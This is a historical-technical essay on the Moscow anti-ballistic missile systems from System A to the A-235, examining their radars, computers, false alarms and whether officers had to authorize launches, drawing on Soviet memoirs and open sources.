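The early-warning network might miss a launch, or an attacker might destroy part of it first. Podvig described a gap that existed in the network in 2002. Russia had closed the Skrunda radar in 1998 under an agreement with Latvia, and only the Don-2N could then detect submarine-launched missiles from some parts of the North Atlantic. It would detect them two to four minutes later than Skrunda would have. DefenceTalk lists newer Voronezh radars in the network, so there may now be fewer directions that only the Don-2N covers.

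In this case the crew can enable fire from when the Don-2N detects the warhead until the warhead drops below an altitude of 100 km, about 37 seconds before it would reach the ground. Detection at a range of 3,700 km leaves about eight minutes, at 1,500 km just under three, and at 1,200 km a little over two. If the warhead flies a depressed trajectory that rises no higher than 120 km, the curve of the Earth hides it from a radar at Moscow until it is about 1,230 km away. At 6 km/s and a 10-degree descent, the crew would have less than two minutes.

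They would also have less evidence. Soviet planners wanted both satellites and radars in the warning network because the two work on different physical principles, so a fault in one was unlikely to appear in the other. Podvig recalls that in 1983 the satellites nearly produced a serious false alarm because their software could not handle reflected sunlight. A crew with only the Don-2N would have no second system to check it against, and would still have to switch from routine duty to combat mode before enabling fire.

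An officer could avoid this rush by enabling the system at the start of a crisis and leaving it enabled for days. But the officer would then be deciding before there was any attack to judge, and a false detection during those days could lead to a launch with no further human approval. Alternatively, the designers could have let the Don-2N switch the system to combat mode automatically whenever it detected an attack. That would save the most time, but it would remove the human decision from the step where the other timelines leave the most time for it.

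## The A-35 in the records of its designers and commanders

Several of the people who built and commanded the A-35 published memoirs or gave interviews after the Soviet Union broke up, but none of them discusses permission to launch. They must have known who could put the system into its combat cycle and whether anyone had to approve a launch. They describe the radars, computers and crews in detail, and their senior commander writes that the nuclear interceptors stayed off the launchers in peacetime.

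Nikolai Ostapenko directed tests at Sary Shagan and was a deputy to Grigory Kisunko, who designed both System A and the A-35. His account is in Ostapenko and Malashevich's interview *Исповедь Главного конструктора* (Confession of the Chief Designer). Colonel General Yuri Votintsev took command of the country's new missile and space defence troops in 1967. *Зона ответственности* (Zone of Responsibility), a collection for the centenary of his birth, contains his memoirs and recollections by officers who served under him.

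### System A and the interception of 1961

Ostapenko says that System A's interceptor, the V-1000, needed an accuracy of 50 to 75 metres and that relying on one guidance radar would have been too risky. A radar measures distance much better than direction. At 200 km, a direction error of a thousandth of a radian, or about a twentieth of a degree, misplaces the target by 200 metres.

The designers therefore used three precision radars, roughly 150 km apart, to locate a target from its distance to each one. Each distance places the target somewhere on a sphere centred on that radar. The three spheres meet at only two points, and one is underground, so the target must be at the other.

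The M-40, a computer built largely from vacuum tubes, did this arithmetic at up to 40,000 operations per second, since nobody could have done it by hand while the warhead was falling. According to the website Computer Museum, its main memory held 4,096 words of 36 bits each, or about 18 kilobytes. The computer worked in a closed loop, taking in radar measurements and sending out commands without a person relaying the figures. Ostapenko recalls that in this programme computers controlled the system for the first time, as well as doing its calculations.

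On 4 March 1961 an R-12 missile took off from Kapustin Yar, on the lower Volga, and flew towards Sary Shagan. From Ostapenko's description of the equipment, the interception went through these steps:

1. The long-range radar, Dunai-2, found the incoming missile.
2. The three precision radars tracked the warhead, which had separated from the body of the missile.
3. The M-40 calculated the warhead's path and the place and time at which an interceptor could meet it.
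4. The V-1000 left its launcher, and another radar picked it up and brought it onto its course.
5. The ground station sent steering commands and finally the command to detonate.

Ostapenko mentions two problems at the start of the attempt, a ban on radio emission and then a computer failure. He does not explain who or what imposed the ban. Messages then appeared on a display board: the V-1000 had launched, the charge had gone off and the warhead was destroyed. The staff confirmed the result when they developed the films from the tracking cameras. According to Votintsev, a search party drove into the steppe on an artillery tractor in late March and found pieces of the warhead one or two kilometres apart.

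The operators' role is harder to reconstruct. The people in front of the board learned of the launch from a message, so they probably did not trigger it, but someone at the launch site could have. The shot list for Net-Film's 1960s film *Experimental missile defense system "A"* includes an operator at the station that sent commands to the interceptor, and a control post at the launch position with "monitoring and launch equipment". A crew could have used that equipment to fire the missile, or only to prepare it and check that it was ready for the computer's signal.

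Nobody in the test had to judge whether an attack was real, because the range staff knew that a Soviet missile was coming, when and from where. They had put the interceptor on its launcher to engage it. In the terms used earlier, people had enabled the engagement before the target took off, even if the computer did everything afterwards.

The success also followed many failures. According to Ostapenko, a V-1000 had come within lethal range of another warhead in November 1960, but its charge failed to destroy the warhead. The team changed the charge, and then 11 more launches failed because of faulty components. He says that after 4 March, all 11 launches against warheads and all 18 for other purposes succeeded.

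The interception itself is well established. Gruntman's independent history, *Intercept 1961*, gives the same date and calls it the first non-nuclear interception of an intermediate-range ballistic missile. Votintsev writes of a "direct hit", as does the Strategic Missile Forces' press service in RIA Novosti's *40 Years Ago Russians Proved That Ballistic Missiles Are Vulnerable* (2001). The V-1000 carried a fragmentation charge, so they probably meant that the fragments struck the warhead.

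### The nuclear explosions of 1961 and 1962

Later in 1961 the military began to test whether the radars could work through nuclear explosions. In Operation K it set off five nuclear charges high above Kazakhstan. Two charges of 1.2 kilotons each exploded on 27 October 1961, at heights of about 300 and 150 km. The other three, of 300 kilotons each, exploded in October and November 1962 at about 290, 150 and 59 km.

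A nuclear explosion at such heights can produce a strong electromagnetic pulse, which drives currents through long wires on the ground. The pulse of 22 October 1962 overloaded a telephone line about 570 km long and disabled a buried power cable. It also reportedly started a fire at a power station in Karaganda.

Moiseenko, who was an officer at Sary Shagan at the time, writes in *Воспоминания об истории КБ системного программирования* (Recollections of the history of a systems programming bureau) that System A launched interceptors with atomic charges in autumn 1961, and that the charges exploded at heights of 100 to 300 km. He remembers seeing poisonous green clouds glowing in the night sky to the west.

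He was probably right about the explosions but wrong about which missiles carried the charges. Histories of the tests agree that they were ballistic missiles from Kapustin Yar. The V-1000 also could not have climbed that high. Colonel Georgy Troshin, a veteran of the missile defence troops and Kisunko's biographer, writes in *Зона ответственности* that the A-35's interceptor covered 20 times the height and range of the V-1000. Published figures give the newer missile a range of 320 to 350 km, so by that ratio the V-1000 could reach only about 17 km. Even if the newer missile covered only 10 times the distance, the V-1000's limit would be about 35 km.

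Moiseenko worked at a computer centre that processed measurements from the flights, and did not need to know what each missile carried. System A was operating during the explosions, so he could easily have assumed that its interceptors carried the charges. Ostapenko, who was closer to the tests, says only that Operation K examined how nuclear explosions affected radars and communications. Votintsev makes a different mistake by dating the operation to December 1956, more than ten years before he joined the missile defence troops.

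Nuclear interceptors needed less accurate guidance, and Ostapenko says that tests with System A in 1961 confirmed that one radar could provide it. But if the first interceptor's nuclear explosion disturbed the radars, an officer approving later shots would have to rely on degraded radar data.

### The A-35's control chain

The A-35's equipment was spread over a circle more than 80 km in radius. Ostapenko lists a main command and computing centre, two pairs of long-range radars, eight firing complexes and, across the whole system, 29 type 5E92b computers. The centre stood near Kubinka, west of Moscow, beside one pair of radars, the Dunai-3, which NATO called Dog House. The other pair, the Dunai-3U or Cat House, was near Chekhov, south of Moscow.

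Ostapenko counts eight firing complexes. Each had its own command post, one radar for the target, two for the interceptors, and two launch positions with four launchers each. That makes 64 launchers in total, which matches the CIA's inventory. The CIA counted only four complexes, presumably because two of Ostapenko's stood at each site.

The Ministry of Defence wanted the A-35 to stop eight Titan-2 and Minuteman-2 missiles. The designers treated each missile as a "paired target", made up of the warhead and the empty missile body flying with it. Each complex had two interceptor radars and could therefore engage both objects in a pair, so eight complexes could engage eight missiles.

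In an engagement, the long-range radars found the attacking missile, one of the complexes received a pair to intercept, and its target radar took over the tracking. The interceptor radars then steered the interceptors and, according to Troshin, also sent the command to detonate their warheads. Neither Troshin nor Ostapenko mentions a switch that would have let the crew withhold that command.

The designers tested this arrangement on Aldan, a smaller version of the A-35 at Sary Shagan. Aldan first launched the new interceptor in April 1962, and its first attempt to intercept a warhead, in early 1968, failed. Troshin writes that on 9 June 1970 crews intercepted both the warhead and the body of a missile in front of the state commission. They used "combat duty" mode and the A-35's general program. After the A-35 went on duty near Moscow, its crews travelled to the range and made more than 25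 successful launches.

Moiseenko helped run Aldan's command centre from 1966 to 1970. The centre had two sets of 5E92b computers, command-post equipment, a data transmission system and a common clock. Data travelled around a ring that linked the centre with the radars and the launch position, and a separate computer recorded all of it. If an officer's permission to launch had passed through the ring as a signal, it should have been in those recordings. Moiseenko describes the recording equipment but doesn't mention such a signal.

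Sources also disagree about where the A-35 got its first warning. According to Podvig's history, the early-warning stations supplied it with data, although the two systems had compatibility problems. Ostapenko insists that the warning system had "no relation" to the A-35. The warning system's designer, Alexander Mints, was a rival of Kisunko's, and Ostapenko may have been defending the independence of his own side's work. When Votintsev took up his post, the Communist Party's secretary for defence, Dmitry Ustinov, asked him to bring the two men's projects together. The weaker the technical link was, the more likely it is that officers passed on the warning and ordered the A-35 into combat mode, at least in its early years.

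General Nikolai Rodionov, who commanded the missile defence corps from 1978, explains in *Зона ответственности* that each A-35 complex had previously intercepted the pair of targets assigned to it. In the modernized A-35M, the command and computing centre controlled all the complexes, and they worked together against one missile that released several objects. An officer at a single complex would no longer have seen the whole engagement or had much basis for approving a shot. If anyone still approved shots, that person most likely sat at the centre.

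Votintsev calls the A-35 a "fully automated" system, and Troshin writes that the A-35M's program provided "fully automated centralized combat control". Both use *avtomatizirovannyi* ("automated"), which leaves room for a person to act, rather than *avtomaticheskii* ("automatic"). This is only weak evidence of a human role, because "fully" suggests the opposite. Troshin was also praising an engineering achievement, which he compares to the American Apollo programme, and was not explaining who had the right to fire.

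The designers wanted to automate the whole engagement. Ostapenko was chief designer of Argun, a firing complex meant for a second stage of the A-35. He says it was to have "full automation of all control", from detecting the targets to destroying them, while tracking up to 100 objects and guiding 24 interceptors at once. His description covers only what happens after a target appears, so an officer might still have had to switch the complex on. The ministry stopped the work in the early 1970s, before Argun had received its interceptors or its new computers.

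### The crews and their false alarms

The A-35M went on combat duty on 15 May 1978, according to Colonel Mikhail Tyurin, then chief engineer of the Kubinka radars. His date supports O'Connor's year of 1978 over the Soviet memo's 1979. Votintsev had organized the troops to work around the clock. The basic unit was a department of 40 to 60 officers. Its chief was responsible for keeping its equipment ready and divided the staff into four shifts and a maintenance group.

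Much of the staff's work was keeping the A-35M running, because its automatic program depended on equipment that needed repair every day. When Tyurin arrived in 1977, the two Kubinka radars needed 68 output stages, the large tubes that produced the radar signal. The site had 101, but 43 had melted or otherwise damaged parts, and the factory could make no more than five new tubes a year. A transmitter ran for barely ten hours on average before it failed, and repairs often took up to five days. Tyurin's staff eventually raised the average to 60 hours.

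The radars also reported missiles that did not exist. Tyurin writes that during the state tests they produced a false ballistic target about once every 500 hours, or roughly every three weeks. Votintsev demanded that his units rule out false information entirely. Tyurin considered this impossible, since a radar set to ignore more false signals will also miss more real targets. But a group he led reduced the rate of false targets more than tenfold, to less than one in about seven months.

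These figures make it very unlikely that the A-35M stood ready in peacetime to fire at anything its long-range radars reported. Several things could have prevented a launch. The target radar at a firing complex might have searched for the reported warhead and found nothing, the system might not have been in combat mode, or an officer might have had to approve the shot. It is unclear from Tyurin's account which of these the designers relied on.

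In November 1978, six months after the system went on duty, a much worse false alarm reached the main command post of the Air Defence Troops. Programmers were still improving the radar software and testing it with a simulator that could imitate a mass missile attack from the United States. The duty engineer at the corps command post was supposed to disconnect the simulator from the data transmission system before a run. He did not, and the system passed the simulated attack up the chain of command as a real one.

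A commission arrived the same day and quickly found the cause. The commander-in-chief punished several officers, including Rodionov and Tyurin. Tyurin does not describe what the officers at the main command post did when the report came in, or whether the firing complexes reacted. The incident shows that a report of an attack could leave the missile defence corps without anyone there confirming it, and that the only protection was one engineer remembering to follow an instruction.

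### Mock-ups on the launchers

The computers probably had no live missiles to launch that day. Votintsev writes that crews fuelled the A-35M's interceptors and fitted their warheads only at the technical base. The launchers held mock-ups, which, judging by their Russian name, imitated the weight and electrical connections of the real missile. O'Connor's account also mentions dummies, but Votintsev commanded these troops and explains why they were used.

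The launchers stood in the open, and the missiles used corrosive liquid fuel. Votintsev called it "simply inadmissible" to keep the missiles there permanently, fuelled and carrying a powerful nuclear charge, because an accident or sabotage could have contaminated a densely populated region. He makes this point about both the original A-35 and the modernized version, so live missiles probably did not stand on the launchers in the early 1970s either.

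In a crisis, crews would have had to prepare missiles weighing about 33 tonnes each and haul them to sites around Moscow. Votintsev says the modernization greatly reduced the time this took but gives no figure. Doing this for dozens of missiles must have taken hours at least, and somebody had to order it.

The same arrangement left Moscow open to a surprise attack. In 1979 the Soviet leadership learned that the United States planned to put 108 Pershing 2 missiles in West Germany, and Votintsev's staff calculated that they could reach Moscow in 10 to 12 minutes. Ustinov, by then the defence minister, asked whether the Air Defence Troops could detect a launch within two or three minutes. Votintsev answered that the Dunai-3U radar could do so for launches from northern and central West Germany, and his engineers later modified its transmitters to cover the south. Even with that warning, the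 interceptors could have been ready in time only if an earlier crisis had already brought them out of storage.

### What the witnesses could know

Rodionov commanded the corps that would have carried out a launch, so he is the witness most likely to have known the procedure. His account of the A-35M describes its tests and central control but not the order to fire. General Alexander Kubarev headed a department responsible for the combat algorithms and programs. His specialists would have known exactly where the program waited for an officer, if it did, but he writes mostly about Votintsev's character and working habits.

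Kubarev also warns that his recollections may contain mistakes, since all the work of putting the system on duty was top secret and he therefore kept no notes. The errors about Operation K show how inaccurate such memories can be. Tyurin's figures for tubes and false targets are more reliable, because he worked with both for years and the figures reflect little credit on his own unit.

Others left too early or worked elsewhere. Ostapenko moved to another institute in June 1973, before the A-35 was complete, and could not have seen the A-35M on duty. Moiseenko knew the computers at the test range, where the people in charge chose both the target and the moment of launch. His silence is weak evidence about the rules for nuclear missiles near Moscow.

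Old quarrels shaped what the witnesses wrote about. The ministry removed Kisunko from the programme in 1975, and Ostapenko and Troshin devote much of their accounts to the officials they blame for it, above all the deputy minister Vladimir Markov. Votintsev, in the same volume as Troshin, credits Markov with developing missile defence energetically. They argue about designs, money and careers, and the firing procedure was not part of the dispute.

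Votintsev readily named who had given an order to fire. In 1963, when he commanded an air defence army in Central Asia, his fighters shot down an aircraft that had crossed the border from Iran. His commander-in-chief wanted to court-martial the pilots. Votintsev replied that he himself had given the order to destroy the aircraft and would have to stand trial with them. He also names the pilots and the officers who directed the fighters during such incidents.

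He wrote nothing comparable about the A-35. The aircraft was a real target, whereas the A-35 never fired at one, so he had no order to recall. The rules for firing nuclear interceptors would also have stayed classified long after people could write about a border incident in their memoirs. His silence therefore doesn't mean that the computers could launch without permission.

Written rules for using the A-35 in combat probably did exist. Votintsev recalls that in 1967 he agreed with the Air Defence Troops' staff on how to prepare a concept for the system's combat use and on the requirements for combat duty. Gavrilin (2008) writes in *Эпоха «классической» ракетно-космической обороны* (The Era of "Classical" Missile and Space Defence) that a directorate of the Ministry of Defence drew up the technical requirements for these systems and that the missile defence corps was responsible for their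 use in combat. The corps's duty instructions would show whether an officer had to authorize the A-35 to fire, and which officer that was.

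## How the A-135 runs an engagement

Published accounts of the A-135 cover almost every step of an engagement, from the first early-warning data to the guidance of the interceptor, but none mentions an officer approving a launch. The fullest account, Missilery.info's *Anti-missile ORS-1/53T6 of ABM complex А-135/ RTC-181 "Amur" /5G60*, calls the system's combat control "fully automatic". It also names a command that enables missile preparation but does not say who or what gives it.

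Missilery.info compiled its account from Russian books and articles, and the English version is evidently a machine translation, so "automatic" could stand for either of the two Russian words. The software probably also mistranslated the Russian abbreviation PU, which can mean either a launcher or a control panel. The English version has an interceptor starting "from the control panel" in 1979, which suggests that a person launched it, but *Soviet A-135 ABM System Locations* lists the same event as the first launch from a silo.

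### From the first warning to detonation

The table sets out the cycle in order.

| Step | Input | Operation | Output | Known human action | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Track from an early-warning radar | A command centre forwards the data | Area for the Don-2N to search | None mentioned | O'Connor; Moiseenko |
| Search and tracking | Warning data, radar echoes | The Don-2N finds objects and follows them | Position and speed of each object | Somebody may order the radar to full power | Missilery.info; *Soviet A-135 ABM System Locations* |
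| Discrimination | Tracks | Computers compare the objects' behaviour | Labels: warhead or decoy | None mentioned | Cheburin's remarks |
| Prediction and assignment | Tracks of likely warheads | Computers extend each path and choose an interceptor | Impact point, meeting point, chosen missile | None mentioned | Cheburin for the choice of missile; the rest is inference |
| Preparation and launch | The enabling command | Computers set the steering angles and the launch time | Launch command | Unknown who or what enables preparation | Missilery.info |
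| Guidance | Radar measurements of target and interceptor | Computers calculate corrections | Radio commands to the missile | None mentioned | Missilery.info; O'Connor |
| Detonation | Positions of target and interceptor | Computers choose the moment | Command to detonate | None mentioned | Inference from the A-35 |

The first step, in which early-warning radars pass data to the Don-2N, is uncertain. O'Connor calls his sequence theoretical. Moiseenko, who ran the bureau that programmed the Don-2N, confirms that the radar was to work from early-warning data, but he does not describe the link. In 2017 Podvig wrote that no outsider knew how far the newer Voronezh radars could be integrated into a missile defence. If they send a track, the Don-2N can start by searching a small patch of sky, but if they send only a general alarm, it has to search a large part of it.

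In peacetime the Don-2N works at low power. When combat mode begins and the sirens sound, people outdoors presumably have 15 to 20 seconds to reach shelter before the radar starts transmitting at full strength, according to *Soviet A-135 ABM System Locations*. The delay hardly matters if warning comes many minutes ahead, but it takes up at least an eighth of the available time if the Don-2N is the first to detect an attack and the crew has less than two minutes.

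Each of the radar's four sides has a round antenna for tracking and a square one for sending commands to interceptors. The antennas are fixed and steer their beams electronically, by shifting the timing of the signal across the surface, so a beam can jump from one object to another almost at once. Computers have to choose where to point the beam each time, because no operator could keep up. According to Missilery.info, the radar could originally track up to 30 ballistic targets, and up to 100 after modernization. The older figure is lower than the 35 Pershings that Soviet officials expected the system to stop, so one of the two numbers is probably imprecise, or the officials assumed that the missiles would not all arrive together.

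For each object, the computers must project the measured path down to the ground, to see whether the object threatens the defended area, and to the heights an interceptor can reach. The first predictions are rough. Missilery.info gives the radar's original error in direction as 0.06 degrees, which misplaces an object by about 1 km at a distance of 1,000 km and by about 40 metres at 40 km. Combining many measurements reduces the error, but the computers must keep correcting the predicted meeting point as the target approaches.

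Discrimination in the atmosphere depends on how quickly the air slows each object:

deceleration = air density × speed² ÷ (2 × ballistic coefficient)

The ballistic coefficient is an object's mass divided by its frontal area and its drag coefficient, so it is high for something heavy and slender. At a height of 70 km and a speed of 7 km/s, a falling warhead with a coefficient of 10,000 kg/m² slows by about 0.2 m/s every second, while an inflated decoy with a coefficient of 20 kg/m² slows by about 100 m/s. After two seconds the decoy is some 200 metres behind, which equals the radar's original error in measuring distance. Cheburin said that the system identifies a warhead in a fraction of a second. That may be true of the calculation, but drag takes longer to produce a difference that the radar can measure. A heavy decoy with the same coefficient as the warhead never falls behind, so this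 test cannot separate the two.

According to Missilery.info, the launch sequence begins with the command "Enabling Missile Preparation". The computers then send the missile its current steering angles, calculate the launch time and count down to it. Once the missile accepts the start signal, its autopilot stores the last set of angles and uses them while the engine burns.

The enabling command is a human authorization for a particular missile or group of missiles if an officer gives it. If the computers give it as soon as they have chosen an interceptor, it is an internal signal, like the "launch permitted" symbol in a fighter's cockpit. The account describes no later pause in which anyone could consent, so a pause for consent would most likely come at this step. But the passage follows a description of early test launches, and crews near Moscow may use a different procedure.

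The silo, whose lid weighs 25 tonnes, has to release the missile within a second of the launch command. The engine burns for four seconds and takes the 53T6 to 5.5 km/s. According to Missilery.info, the missile reaches 30 km in six seconds, though at constant acceleration it would need about seven and a half. Either time is shorter than the 10 seconds assumed earlier, based on a slower missile, and would give an officer a few more seconds before launch.

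It would also make an abort in flight almost useless. While the engine burns, radio contact with the missile is poor or absent. The ground station reaches the missile's transponder, a device that answers the radar's signal, only after the engine stops. For an interception at 30 km, that leaves two to four seconds to send an abort order. The radar uses the same link for "guidance and other commands", which probably include the order to detonate, as on the A-35.

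### The computers and the programmers in Gomel

In 1968 Kisunko told the computer designer Vsevolod Burtsev that the next missile defence would need a computer capable of at least 100 million operations per second. The best machines of the time reached 5 million, as Burtsev (1998) recalls in *Параллелизм вычислительных процессов и развитие архитектуры суперЭВМ* (Parallel Computing and the Development of Supercomputer Architecture). Burtsev's answer was the Elbrus, a computer in which up to ten processors shared the work. According to Computer Museum, the Elbrus-1 was completed in 1980 and ran 15 million operations per second. The ten-processor Elbrus-2 followed in 1985 and ran 125 million.

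*Soviet A-135 ABM System Locations* lists four ten-processor Elbrus-2 machines at the Sofrino command post, at 250 million operations per second each and 1,000 million in total. Burtsev's figure of 125 million per machine comes from the official trials and is more reliable, so the total was probably nearer 500 million. Moiseenko mentions only two ten-processor Elbrus machines, one for the radar and one for the command post in the same building. The other two may have been reserves. According to Burtsev's data sheet, a full Elbrus-2 held up to 16 million 72-bit words, about 144 megabytes, and the installation covered 2,290 square metres.

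The designers also had to keep hardware failures from stopping a battle, so they set a target of 0.999 for the probability of completing a combat cycle, which allows one failure in a thousand cycles. Each module checked its own results, and the machine automatically disconnected a faulty module and shifted its work to the others. The early machines may have fallen short of this target. *Soviet A-135 ABM System Locations* says that the Elbrus-2 needed a redesign in 1992 to make it reliable, and by then the A-135 had been on trial duty since February 1991.

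Three organizations developed the software. The Radio Engineering Institute in Moscow designed the radar's algorithms, and Moiseenko's system programming bureau in Gomel, Belarus, turned them into programs. A team at a different institute, NIIRP, wrote both the algorithms and the programs for the command and computing post. If the software ever waited for an officer's consent to launch, that step was most likely in the command post's programs, which Moiseenko's staff did not write. His silence about it is therefore weak evidence that there was no such step.

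The bureau had moved from Novosibirsk to Gomel in 1974 and at first had no computer there. By 1977 it had installed three general-purpose machines, which it programmed to imitate the Elbrus so that work on the Don-2N could start before the Elbrus existed. Alexander Koval led the project with a team of mostly new graduates. Moiseenko knew from earlier systems how much time programmers lost when they had no simulation centre and had to wait for the hardware at the test range. The government ordered a simulation centre for Gomel, but the ministry did not release the money. An official showed Moiseenko a two-metre steel cabinet full of similar decrees that had never been carried out.

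Moiseenko eventually got the centre, with its own Elbrus machines, in the early 1980s. By 1981 his staff had finished the radar programs for the test range on the Elbrus-1, and later transferred them to the Elbrus-2. The programs for the Moscow radar were ready for preliminary tests in autumn 1987. Moiseenko says many changes to equipment and software followed before the state trials of 1989.

### The Amur-P trials

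Amur-P was the version of the A-135 at Sary Shagan. It had a command post, silos and the Don-2NP radar, which had one working side instead of four. The short-range interceptor had first flown in November 1973, before the rest of the complex was ready. Hot ionized gas around the missile blocked its antennas, and there was no stable control link from the ground until the 17th launch. Amur-P first guided an interceptor in a closed loop in July 1981. In April 1982, a 53T6 passed within about 50 metres of a real ballistic target at a range of 40 km.

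That miss is close to what the radar's direction error would produce at this distance, and a nuclear charge could easily make up for it. On 18 June 1982, during a large Soviet military exercise, two interceptors from Amur-P also engaged a Pioner medium-range missile and a submarine-launched R-29.

Missilery.info gives the following numbers for the later trials.

| Period | Long-range 51T6 launched | Short-range 53T6 launched | Target missiles | Passing objects tracked |
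|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1982 to March 1984, Elbrus-1 | 8 | 5 | 9 | 27 |
| March to October 1987, Elbrus-2 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 36 |
| January to July 1988 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| State trials, 1989 | 3 | 4 | 14 | Not given |

*Soviet A-135 ABM System Locations* lists three 53T6 launches in 1987, not five. The target missiles in the table add up to 30, but Missilery.info's own total for the whole life of Amur-P is 28, so some must have been counted twice. The site's other totals are 19 launches of the 51T6, 37 of the 53T6 and 1,900 modelling cycles.

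In 1987 the testers had two target missiles for seven interceptors, so several interceptors must have shared a target or flown against a simulated one. The testers had also developed ways to run the automatic sequence without launching an interceptor, and they ran it this way many more times than with real launches. In an "electronic launch" the complex tracked a real or simulated target and guided an interceptor that existed only in the computer. In a "cold launch" it took a real missile in its silo through every step of the preparation and launch sequence, including the irreversible ones, without launching it.

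According to both chronologies, the 1987 trials showed that the system met its specification, including the destruction of manoeuvrable Pershing 2 warheads. Yet Podvig writes on Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces that the Ministry of Defence sent the system back to industry that year. Both accounts may be true if the system met its specification but the equipment was not ready for service. The Pershing 2 claim needs caution because the testers had no American missile to shoot at and must have used a substitute or a simulation.

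The trials are good evidence for the claims about tracking and guidance, but much weaker evidence about decoys. According to Missilery.info, another radar at the range, Neman-P, observed special missile launches to measure how groups of warheads and decoys behave, and engineers used the results to test additional selection algorithms for the A-135. The system's success rate in telling warheads from decoys has never been made public. The Soviets expected to stop only one or two intercontinental missiles, which suggests that the rate was modest.

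In February 1994, an American space shuttle released six metal spheres to test whether radars could detect small objects in orbit. The Don-2N tracked the smallest, 5 cm across, at 1,500 to 2,000 km, and writers often cite this as proof of the radar's capabilities. Nobody was trying to disguise one object as another, so the experiment did not test decoy discrimination, although *Soviet A-135 ABM System Locations* says it has "massive implications" for it. A more sensitive radar also picks up more debris, which gives the computers more to sort.

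### Fixed rules and the errors they allow

A program of this kind can run a whole battle without learning from data. An engineer might write a rule that labels an object a warhead if it has slowed by less than a certain amount at a certain height. The engineer chooses that limit after studying test flights, and in combat the program applies it unchanged to every object. A modern machine-learning classifier gets many of its parameters from training on examples, whereas here people worked out the rules from the measurements. The A-135's actual rules are secret, but this description fits Moiseenko's account, in which one institute devised the algorithms and his programmers coded them.

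Fixed rules can be hard to check. Burtsev wrote in the 1970s that programs for such tasks ran to hundreds of thousands of instructions, more than people could maintain by hand while constantly improving the system. He also pointed out that a scientist can repeat a calculation to check the result, while a real-time system has to deliver a reliable answer within a fixed interval.

The software can produce a false track by joining noise, reflections or test signals into an object that does not exist. The A-35M's radars did this regularly, and in 1978 its simulator sent an imaginary American attack up the chain of command. The A-135 could have a similar accident. Missilery.info says that the radar's operators regularly train against simulated missiles in real time, with all the defence's systems taking part, but does not say what keeps a simulated target from triggering a real launch command.

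These exercises show that the operators have something to practise, though it may only be watching and reporting. *Soviet A-135 ABM System Locations* lists images of an engagement as it appears in the commander's office, including one of a massive exchange. The designers evidently wanted the commander to follow the battle, but the commander may not have a control for permitting or stopping a launch.

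The program can also track a real object correctly and give it the wrong label. A strict limit on what counts as a warhead lets fewer decoys pass as warheads but raises the chance of letting a real warhead through. Engineers have to weigh the risk of wasting interceptors against the risk of a hit on Moscow long before they know what decoys the attacker will use. An officer who sees only the label on a screen is unlikely to notice that it is wrong.

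The hardest errors to find in advance come from untested combinations of conditions. A real attack might bring jamming, a failed processor, heavy decoys and the after-effects of a nuclear explosion all at once. Twelve conditions that can each be present or absent give 4,096 combinations, more than twice the 1,900 modelling cycles at Amur-P. Simulation also doesn't reveal mistaken assumptions shared by the people who wrote the simulator and the people who wrote the combat program, for example about how a decoy behaves.

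### Upgrades and the successor

In the early 2000s a network of Elbrus-90 micro servers replaced the Elbrus-2 machines at Sofrino. Podvig dates the modernization of the radar to about 2007. Missilery.info also mentions work on better combat algorithms for the radar, so the rules have probably changed. The designers could have used these changes to add or remove a point where the program waits for a person, but none of these sources says that they did either.

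Three reports on the new short-range interceptor, the 53T6M, cover the missile but not the crew's part in firing it. DFRLab describes a November 2017 test in which the missile hit a mock target. CSIS's *Russia Tests New Anti-Ballistic Missile Interceptor* reports that the officer Andrei Prikhodko praised its range, precision and service life after another test in February 2018. Shaikh (2020), in *Russian Tests Anti-Ballistic Missile Interceptor*, records a further launch in November 2020.

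The A-235 is the planned successor to the whole system. According to the Soviet memo of 1985, it was to intercept 8 to 12 complex targets, meaning warheads with their decoys, and be ready for tests in 1995. Progress since then has been very slow. Many writers call the new system Nudol, but Hendrickx, in *Aerostat*, found no convincing documentary evidence that Nudol will be part of the A-235. Nudol is a mobile missile that American intelligence regards as an anti-satellite weapon, and in November 2021 it destroyed an old Soviet satellite. Hendrickx thinks a different project, Aerostat, is more likely to be the long-range layer of Moscow's defences.

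StateWatch's *Project Nudol*, the newest source on these programmes, draws on leaked factory documents to add another candidate, a missile complex with the index 103T6, apparently named Svyatogor. Hendrickx had seen this index in a company report and wondered whether it was a misprint. The documents indicate that it is a separate project that shares many components with Nudol. StateWatch suggests that it could become one layer of the A-235, because the older Moscow interceptors also have "T6" in their names.

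The new missiles could change how much a person can do after launch. The 53T6 is guided from the ground, while Nudol and Aerostat appear to carry an optical homing head that finds the target in the last stage of flight. The missile itself would then make the final selection between a warhead and a nearby decoy, and no operator could check it in time. However, the longer flight of a long-range interceptor would leave more time to abort. At 5 km/s it would take more than three minutes to reach a target 1,000 km away, so an abort by radio would be far more practical than with the 53T6, if the designers included that function.

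Hendrickx traces contracts and suppliers, and StateWatch's documents cover components, fuel ingredients and a resin shortage. Neither mentions the operators or who would authorize a launch.

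## Custody of the nuclear warheads and release authority

The interceptors in the silos around Moscow reportedly carry no nuclear warheads in peacetime, Podvig wrote in 2017, citing a 2011 article by the analyst Alexander Stukalin in *Moscow Defense Brief*. If so, the warheads would be stored at Borovsk-1, about 80 km south-west of Moscow, and troops would fit them only in a "threatening period", the Russian term for a time of rising tension before a possible war.

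### From the store to the silo

Borovsk is also where crews assembled and fuelled the A-35's missiles. Podvig doesn't describe how the present warheads would get from there to the silos. But *Non-strategic weapons storage and deployment procedures in Russia* (2022), a note on his website, sets out the usual steps for air-delivered weapons and road-mobile missiles, and says the main principles are the same for all Russian nuclear weapons.

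The 12th Main Directorate of the Ministry of Defence has custody of every warhead not on a missile or an aircraft. When an order comes to raise readiness, its troops take the warheads out of storage in their containers, load them onto special trucks and drive them to an agreed point, where they unpack the warheads for fitting to the missiles. The crews who would fire a weapon receive it very late. At air bases, for example, the Directorate keeps custody until troops load the weapon onto an aircraft that is ready to take off.

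Interceptors in silos can't drive to a meeting point as road-mobile missiles can, so the trucks would have to visit all five launch sites. The sites are roughly 75 to 135 km from the town of Borovsk in a straight line, so a convoy averaging 40 km/h would need about two to three and a half hours to reach a site, not counting detours.

The time needed to fit a warhead to a 53T6 is not public. If it were two hours per missile, one team would need 32 hours to arm a site with 16 interceptors, and four teams would need eight. The real figure could be much lower, but arming the whole force would still take far longer than the half-hour flight of an intercontinental missile.

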